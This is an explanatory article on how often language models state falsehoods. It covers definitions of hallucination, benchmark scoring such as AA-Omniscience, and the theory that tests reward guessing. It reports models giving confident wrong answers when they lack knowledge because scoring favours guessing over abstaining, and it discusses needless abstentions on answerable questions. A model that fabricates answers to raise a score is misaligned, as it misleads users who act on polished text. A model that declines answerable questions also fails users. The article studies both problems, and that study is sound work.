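# AI capability and reliability: how often language models state falsehoods, and how input length changes the rate

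## What do capability, reliability and hallucination mean here?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and companies offer it to the public through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that can write working software may also give a wrong date of birth in a fluent sentence, or describe a clause that does not appear in a contract the user has uploaded. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition covers the wrong date of birth but, as explained below, not every case like the contract. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent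 concern about AI. That category included hallucinations, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of an English word. To write an answer, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes about 400 of these steps.

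That loop doesn't look up facts unless the model has a search tool and uses it. The right token tends to have a high probability if the fact appeared often in training. Otherwise, the model still has to produce a token, and it can write a plausible date as easily as a true one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the first author's birthday as an example. A model that has completed only its first stage of training will spell everything correctly but may invent the date. Later stages teach models to decline some such questions, with mixed success. When OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

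The text in front of the model sits in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, likens the window to working memory, as distinct from the material the model learned from in training. A lot goes into it:

- the developer's standing instructions
- the conversation so far
- any documents and images the user has supplied
- descriptions of the tools the model may use, and whatever those tools have returned, such as a web page
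- the reply in progress, including any reasoning the model writes out before it answers

Several Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, have a context window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Context length is the number of tokens in a given input. It can grow without the user noticing because the whole earlier conversation is included with each new message, so a one-line question late in a long conversation may result in a very long input.

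A model's answer can draw on training and the context window, and evaluators test these with different questions. The model must answer a closed-book question from training alone, without documents or search. A document-grounded question comes with a text, and the model must answer from that text.

### False about the world, or missing from the text

In an invented example, a baker rents a shop on a lease of three sentences. The rent is 1,800 euros, due on the first of the month. The tenant insures the ovens at her own cost. Either side may end the lease on 60 days' written notice. Later the baker and the landlord sign an amendment that cuts the notice period to 30 days, but nobody puts it in the file. The baker forgets about the amendment, uploads the original lease and asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give.

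If the model answers "60 days", it has read the lease correctly, but the baker now believes something false. If it answers "30 days", perhaps because that is a common term in leases, the answer is true, but nothing in the supplied text supports it. "90 days" would be both false and unsupported. A grader who had only the lease would pass 60 and fail 30, while one who phoned the landlord would pass 30 and fail 60.

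A guessed answer fails even if it happens to be right, because the baker asked about a document and can't tell a lucky guess from a correct reading. The next guess, perhaps about the ovens, could be wrong.

Some researchers would not call "60 days" a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter, called factuality. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was out of date after Paris 2024, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. In another example, a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris,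 the answer is true of the world but still a hallucination, because it conflicts with the document.

Bang and colleagues argue that checking truth about the world requires an outside authority, which can be hard to pin down and sometimes controversial, whereas checking consistency with a source requires only the source. The consistency check works well for documents but less well for training data, which outsiders mostly cannot inspect. They work around this by writing questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. It also doesn't help a user much to learn that a false answer faithfully reflects something false or outdated in the training data.

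*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses an older scheme that counts both failures as hallucinations and sorts them into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this confuses where an error came from with how a grader judges it. The objection is fair for anyone trying to repair a model, but the broad definition is more practical for someone who has to act on an answer. Under that definition, a hallucination is a statement the model presents as fact that is false or that the supplied text does not support. Anyone quoting a rate then needs to say which of the two they checked, because the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

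### Wrong answers, omissions and needless abstentions

Suppose the baker now asks what the lease obliges her to pay for. The right answer is the rent and the insurance on the ovens. "The rent and all repairs" is a wrong answer. "The rent" is an omission. It is true but leaves out the insurance, so she may end up with uninsured ovens. "The lease does not specify" is a needless abstention. An abstention is any reply that declines to answer or states that the answer is not known. This one loses her the minute it takes to read three sentences. The omission contains no hallucination, but it could easily do her the most harm.

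Sometimes a model should abstain. If the baker asks who pays for a broken window, the model should say that the lease doesn't specify. A specific answer, such as "the landlord", would be a fabrication. Evaluators deliberately include such questions as absent-fact probes. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company has used an obvious version in which the prompt refers to an attachment that isn't there.

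A program that refused every question would get full marks on a test made up only of unanswerable ones. Bang and colleagues therefore combine questions about things that do not exist, which a model should refuse, with Wikipedia questions that it ought to be able to answer.

Most tests report only accuracy, the share of all questions the model gets right. Wrong answers, omissions and needless abstentions typically all score zero, so the total doesn't show which of them occurred. OpenAI gave an example in 2025 using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, getting 24% right compared with 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

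One remedy is the net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstention. On those figures GPT-5-thinking-mini gets −4 and o4-mini gets −51. The net score arbitrarily lets one wrong answer cancel exactly one right answer, however much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They also concede that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple; a reply that begins "I would guess" does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

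### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at its best, or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions.

Suppose a baker has a model read the twenty orders that arrive by email each day and fill in the delivery sheet. It gets 95% of them right, which comes to about one mistake a day. How much checking she has to do at that accuracy depends on whether she can predict where the mistakes will fall. If they are all in orders written in Portuguese, she can read those herself and leave the rest alone. But if they can fall anywhere, the school's standing order may come out right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, even though the email is identical. Nothing on the sheet marks the wrong line, so she has to check all twenty orders, which is most of the work she was hoping to avoid.

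Rabanser and colleagues make the same complaint about tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. They argue that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They borrow a fuller notion of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It covers whether a system behaves the same way when a task is repeated, whether it holds up when the wording or conditions change, and whether its stated confidence predicts its success. They also measure how bad the failures are, but leave that out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophic failures. Capability does not guarantee reliability in this sense, and a less capable model can still be dependable within a narrow range of work.

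Hallucinations are particularly damaging because they look like the rest of the text and, unlike an error message, don't show the reader where the problem is. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that using a chatbot encourages people to assume that a polished answer is correct.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. They say that unattended, high-stakes work would need somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped being a problem, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. At 99.9%, the baker would see one mistake in fifty days and would probably stop checking. Whether she should depends on how much harm a mistake could do, since it might be a late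 loaf or walnuts in the wrong cake.

### Why there is no single hallucination rate

A model has no single hallucination rate, most plainly because the rate depends on the questions asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, reports errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual mistakes. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, and it warns readers to expect much higher rates than in ordinary use. A test that asked only for country capitals would give a much lower rate than ordinary use.

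Access to search changes the figure too. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's factual accuracy without web search or other tools, so the tests measured memory, but most people's chatbots can search. Axios reports that grounding answers in retrieved documents has begun to improve accuracy, though not to 100%. A model that answers from a web page instead of memory can still misreport the page.

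The two 2025 models' "hallucination rates" on SimpleQA also vary considerably depending on what the wrong answers are divided by. The first row below shows the error rate OpenAI reported, and the other two are calculated from its figures.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 54% | 76% |
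| all responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

The bottom row is close to the definition in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely cited test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, which divides wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers overall. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 9 wrong and abstains once has a hallucination rate of 90% by this definition. A model with 10 right, 45 wrong and 45 abstentions has a rate of 50%, although it has given five times as many wrong answers.

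Lastly, researchers can measure errors per claim or per answer. In 2025 OpenAI did both on ChatGPT traffic, with browsing switched on. For its o3 model, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer GPT-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the error rate fell nearly threefold per claim but more than fourfold per answer. Neither rate can be calculated from the other. An o3 answer contained about nine claims on average, and if the errors had been spread at random, roughly 70% of answers would have contained at least one. The observed 22% is lower partly because it counts only major errors, and probably also because errors cluster in the same answers. The rate per claim is more useful to an editor checking an article line by line, while the baker, who reads one answer and acts on it, needs the rate per answer.

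## How often do models give wrong answers from memory?

With search switched off, four leading models of late 2026 gave wrong answers to between 2% and 17% of difficult professional questions. The spread is due less to differences in the models' knowledge than to how they responded when they lacked the answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave no full answer to about half the questions and was almost never wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered nearly all of them, so it got far more right than Argon but also more wrong. The figures come from AA-Omniscience, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers.

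### The questions and the grading

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version of the test. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains:

- business
- humanities and social sciences
- health
- law
- software engineering
- science, engineering and mathematics

Together these fields account for 44% of US wages, and people working in them already use language models heavily.

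An automated program took facts from official documentation and recognised reference works, drafted a question on each, then revised or discarded the draft. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a fact about a web page rather than about programming. Every surviving question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, that was meant to be known only by experts in the field. To make sure the questions were hard enough, Jackson and colleagues also tried them on models from many companies.

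The model under test receives the question without any documents or tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then compares the reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, since it is accurate but less precise than required. "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a reliable source, the reply is graded "not attempted", which means it abstained.

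Those grades give exact formulas for accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. With *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, called the Omniscience Index in the 2025 paper, runs from −100 to 100. A model that scores zero gives as many wrong answers as right ones. A partial answer gets no credit towards accuracy and no penalty in the net score, but it lowers the hallucination rate because it adds to the denominator and not the numerator.

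### Version 1.1

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of its question set, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. According to its methodology page, the company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with 600 it had published earlier. It also added new questions and fixed others that were ambiguous or contained errors. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers; the original study used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

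Net scores were 2 points lower on average on the new questions, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have fallen much further than the rest. The methodology page warns against comparing the two versions directly, and subtracting a point or two from an old score would not make it comparable, because the change varies by model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model 50% accuracy, a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42 on the old questions. On the new ones, it has about 48% accuracy, a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score of 46, and its wrong answers fell from about 7.5 per 100 questions to about 2. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

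A plausible explanation is that the faulty questions lowered Argon's score more than other models' scores. A model that answers only when it is nearly sure will lose marks mainly where the answer key is wrong, and version 1.1 corrected part of the key. This is a guess, and the change of grader or the new mix of questions could also have contributed.

### The scores in late 2026

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis maintains, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable was wrong on about 79 − 67 = 12 questions in 100. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 100 − 79 − 12 = 9. Of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, it therefore gave wrong answers to 12, a hallucination rate of 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are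 whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

The table compares Fable with three models for which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures from October. All four were tested on the version 1.1 questions. A "≈" marks a number calculated from the published ones, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

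| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max, with fallback) | 79 | ≈12 | ≈9 | ≈57% | 67 | ≈13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | ≈5 | ≈37 | 11% | 54 | ≈7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65 | ≈17 | ≈17 | 50% | 48 | ≈21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≈48 | ≈2 | ≈50 | 4% | 46 | ≈4% |

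"With fallback" means that another model answers the questions that get flagged. The 79% is therefore a combined score for both models. Customers probably get this combination, but the score doesn't cleanly measure what Fable 5.2 alone has learned.

Fable answered the most questions correctly and had the best net score, but its hallucination rate was 57%, which means that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time. This doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. About 13% of its definite answers were wrong, as the last column shows. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 21%, even though its hallucination rate was lower.

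A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be right to answer as often as it does. Suppose it has a probability *q* of answering a question correctly. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, answering gains *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. To get the best net score, a model should therefore answer every question on which it has better than even odds, even though it will get a fair number of them wrong. For example, a model with an 80% chance on every question should answer them all. Out of 100 questions, it would on average get 80 right and 20 wrong, for a net score of 60, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstained.

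The even-odds threshold follows from the penalty chosen for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues adopted an earlier suggestion to deduct a fixed amount for each wrong answer, and they chose one point. Fable gave 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 7 more wrong ones. The two models would therefore tie if the penalty were about three points, and Carbon would be ahead with any heavier penalty. With a three-point penalty, a model should answer only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right. A lawyer checking a limitation period might well want a higher threshold.

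### Models that score well by declining

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the December board, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. Its name indicates that it has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion.

A model as small as LFM3 can't hold many expert facts, but it doesn't need them to have a low hallucination rate. A rate of 8% means that, of every 100 questions the model didn't answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partial answer on 92. If such a model answered 5 questions in 100 correctly, it would get about 8 wrong and abstain or give a partial answer on about 87, for a net score of about −3. It would be nearly useless as a source of facts, though it would usually avoid giving wrong answers.

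In the first round of results, in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%. Its accuracy was 16%, so it was wrong on about 22 questions in 100, more than it got right, and its net score was about −6. Jackson and colleagues point out a related weakness in their net score. A program that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

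Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, a single score that combines nine tests. The index does not use the net score. Accuracy counts for 10 points out of 100, and the share of failures without a wrong answer (100% minus the hallucination rate) counts for another 5. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon (high) each get about 10 of those 15 points, although their net scores are 13 apart. A program that abstains from every question would get 5. The same grades therefore put Fable well ahead, level with Carbon, or below several models, depending on which summary someone quotes.

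### More answers, more errors

A new version of a model can answer more or fewer questions without getting much better at identifying which ones it can answer correctly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. That is an improvement if measured by accuracy alone, but a decline if measured by the number of errors. The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is easy to raise this way because the extra right answers only have to outnumber the extra wrong ones.

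Google's two models differ in a similar way. Gemini 4 Carbon (high) got about 10 more questions right per 100 than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong, so roughly four in five of its additional answers were correct. Its net score was clearly better, but Argon's results were preferable for anyone who considers one wrong answer more harmful than four right answers are helpful.

The reasoning setting also matters. Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium and 11% at high, a gap as large as the one between Argon and Carbon (high). A model that works on a question for longer may more often find an answer that looks good enough to give, which would make more of its failures wrong answers. Fable 5.2 barely changed across its top three settings, with accuracy going from 77% to 78% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 65 to 67.

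Models can give fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones. On the old question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it gave a wrong answer almost every time it lacked the right one. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 51%, and its accuracy was no lower. If Astra had chosen its additional abstentions at random, it should have lost some correct answers too. Either it had become better at identifying the questions it would get wrong, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it lost.

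Argon's caution did lower its accuracy, which on the old set was 5 points below that of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 13 points below Astra's 63%. Yet Argon and Astra had almost the same net scores, 42 and 43. Astra gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions and Argon about 7.5. A company choosing between them on net score alone would not see that Astra was wrong more than twice as often.

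### The first results, in November 2025

A year earlier, when Jackson and colleagues published the test, only three of their 36 models had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong. Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (high) answered slightly more questions correctly, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. GPT-5 was wrong on about half of all questions, which gives a net score of about −10.

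The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon broke the record with a net score of 13, making it one of four models out of 40 that had scored above zero by then. It improved by knowing more answers. It was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, which puts it at about 53% right, and a net score of 13 then implies that it was wrong on about 40% of the questions. By spring 2026, the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 57%, from GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, from a version of Grok 4.20. No single model combined a hallucination rate that low with accuracy near the top until the autumn, and Gemini 4 Carbon is the clearest example of one that did.

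Scores rose from 4.8 to 67 over the year, but the questions changed in October 2026, so the difference isn't an exact measure of progress. The new questions can't explain the rise, because they lowered most scores.

Some findings in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), still help in reading the current leaderboard because they concern the test more than the models of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A single net score averages over these differences, so a hospital and a law firm could sensibly have picked different models. General ability didn't predict the net score. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that scored well below the leaders on most other tests, had a higher net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was larger and more capable overall. Among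 models whose size is public, the bigger ones tended to answer more questions correctly, but they weren't consistently better at abstaining.

### Hard questions, no search, no credit for hedging

The failure rate on this test is high partly by design. Its makers kept questions that models found difficult, and for version 1.1 they removed those that had become easy. The rate of 12 wrong answers in 100 is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot will be wrong about everyday matters such as bus passes or tax forms.

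The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another test of factual accuracy, started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then kept only those that were still challenging for models. It also required Wikipedia to support every answer, so that a model had probably met the fact in training. This makes it a fairer test of recall than one built on obscure facts, but its error rate still isn't the rate for users' questions, because the filter removed the ones that models handle easily. Estimating the rate in everyday use requires evidence from real conversations.

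This complaint affects comparisons between models less than it affects the rates themselves, because every model faces the same questions. But Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions only once. With 3,000 questions and an accuracy of 79%, random variation in which questions are included gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the one-point gaps between Fable's reasoning settings mean little.

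Faults in the answer key matter more as models improve. OpenAI's original SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini differed widely, contained incorrect reference answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) was designed to fix this, with 1,000 questions selected and corrected from the original, a better-balanced mix and an improved automatic grader. Like AA-Omniscience, it tests models without tools. A few bad reference answers hardly affect a comparison between models that are wrong 30% and 50% of the time. But if 2 reference answers in 100 were wrong, a flawless model would appear to make 2 errors in 100, the same rate as Argon now. For the most cautious models, some apparent hallucinations could be mistakes in the answer key.

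The test's lack of search is a more serious objection, since most people's chatbots can search. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs knowledge to search well. In the launch announcement's example, a user asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model unfamiliar with the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and give a confident but wrong answer. A model also has to detect a gap in its knowledge before it has any reason to search. On this argument, an abstention in the test corresponds to a search in real use, and Argon's failure to answer half the questions matters less than it seems, because a search engine could supply many of the answers. Fable's 12 wrong answers would be more worrying, since a model that already has an answer may not check it.

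The argument is sensible, but AA-Omniscience doesn't establish it. The test never gives an abstaining model a search tool to see whether it uses the tool and reads the results correctly. A model could also search for every date and figure, however sure it was, and its closed-book score would then be a poor guide to its errors in practice.

Hedged answers raise a smaller difficulty. Jackson and colleagues reserve the "not attempted" grade for replies that give no answer. Read literally, their definitions would make "probably 28.0, but check a table" incorrect, just like a flat "28.0". But if a hallucination is something the model presents as fact, the hedged reply is arguably not one, because it includes a warning. Vague answers also get no credit, even though an engineer making a rough estimate might be happy with "about 25" for the coal coke. The test therefore probably overstates how often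 models mislead people who read the caveats, though by how much depends on how often models hedge when told to answer only if confident.

However, those same instructions told the models that no answer was better than a wrong one, which few people tell a chatbot before asking a question. Even with the instructions, two of the four models in the table gave a wrong answer to at least half of the questions they failed to get right. Without them, the models would presumably abstain less, and their error rates on questions this hard could well be higher than those in the table.

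## Why do models guess when they do not know?

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang give two causes for guessing, in a paper they released through OpenAI in September 2025 and revised for *Nature* in 2026. The first stage of training produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text. Later stages could correct this, but developers mostly judge models by tests on which guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

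### Generating true statements is harder than recognising them

The first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model by fitting it to a huge collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, and training pushes those probabilities towards the frequencies in the collection. Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model would produce falsehoods even if the collection contained none.

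They answer by way of an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the training text and therefore true, and half drawn at random from all the plausible false ones. The task, which they call Is-It-Valid, is to sort the pile. Any base model can be turned into a sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods:

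error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, compares the share of the model's output above the threshold with the share of the training text above it. It is zero if the two shares match, which is a weak form of calibration.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. The first is a false statement above the threshold. Each one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice its share. The second is a true statement below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the pile. A calibrated model must then put about 30% of its own output below the threshold as well. Nearly all of that output has to be false, because there are at most |*V*| true statements below the threshold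 and the model generates each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

The bound can be calculated for a single unknown birthday, which has 365 possible dates, 364 of them wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. That is right for the false half of the pile and wrong for the true half, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With *δ* at zero, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

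Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, so its misclassification rate is close to zero and the bound no longer implies that the model must make errors.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can count the facts a model has failed to learn, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to language models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

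The later version also covers prompts and abstentions. For *N* training examples, of which a share *sr* concern a question answered only once, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so with a billion examples and a once-only share of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher one from the same assumptions.

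Training text can contain many examples of "I don't know", and the theorem allows for them, but a base model can still guess. It learns how often writers abstain, and they abstained when they themselves lacked a fact, which has little to do with whether the model has learned it. The writer of an obituary knew the date of birth, for example, so a model that imitates obituaries will produce a date even if it has never seen the right one.

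The results depend on several assumptions:

- The training text contains only valid statements.
- The set of plausible statements is finite, and each one is either valid or an error, with no degrees in between.
- The base model is calibrated, so *δ* is small.
- For the result about once-only facts, each fact is random, unrelated to the others, and written in only one way.

Errors in the training text would probably make matters worse, since a model can copy them, and so would facts that can be written in many ways. The argument depends more on the assumption that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if a model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the quantity that pretraining minimises, so pretraining should remove most of the discrepancy. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4,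 whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Models that have been through later training may not be well calibrated.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2023 framework also defines "fact" narrowly, counting a statement as true only if it is in the source of the training text. If a model trained on Wikipedia writes a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia, the sentence counts as a hallucination. The framework also covers only text generated without a prompt. For these reasons, the 20% in the birthday example isn't a forecast for any chatbot.

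In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested how hallucination varies with once-only facts and miscalibration. They tried to fit exact coefficients, but these varied a lot with the type of model, its size and the data, so they report only the direction of the effects. They also made a model miscalibrated on purpose, by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less. This is consistent with the bound, which permits a lower error rate when miscalibration is greater.

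Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every falsehood that models make up. Models are known for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to be cited in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause in this case is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

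Developers train a base model further before releasing it, partly to reduce hallucination. The second half of the argument is about why this has only partly worked.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365. Whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, provided the key accepts at least one of a finite list of possible answers. This is because at least one answer on the list must have a nonzero chance of being right.

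This applies equally to models that can search the web. If the search finds nothing useful, guessing is still worth more than admitting failure.

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert questions. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

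How test scores affect a model's behaviour is less certain. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but claims that developers choose their data, designs and training methods based on these scores, which leads to models that guess. This is plausible, but the survey of ten tests doesn't measure the effect. More direct evidence comes from the training experiments described below, which use the same right-or-wrong score as the model's reward.

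### The confidence-threshold rule

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and score answers as follows: 1 point if right, 0 for abstaining, and minus *t*/(1 − *t*) if wrong. A model with a probability *q* of being right then expects

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is positive when *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, and expanding both sides leaves *q* > *t*. Answering therefore pays only if the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

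At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The same model's expected score is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
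|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The second column of scores is the net score used in AA-Omniscience. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues would also state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and build it into the tests that developers already watch instead of creating additional specialised ones. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some scoring rule. Stating it allows a single model to do well under all of them by adjusting how often it answers.

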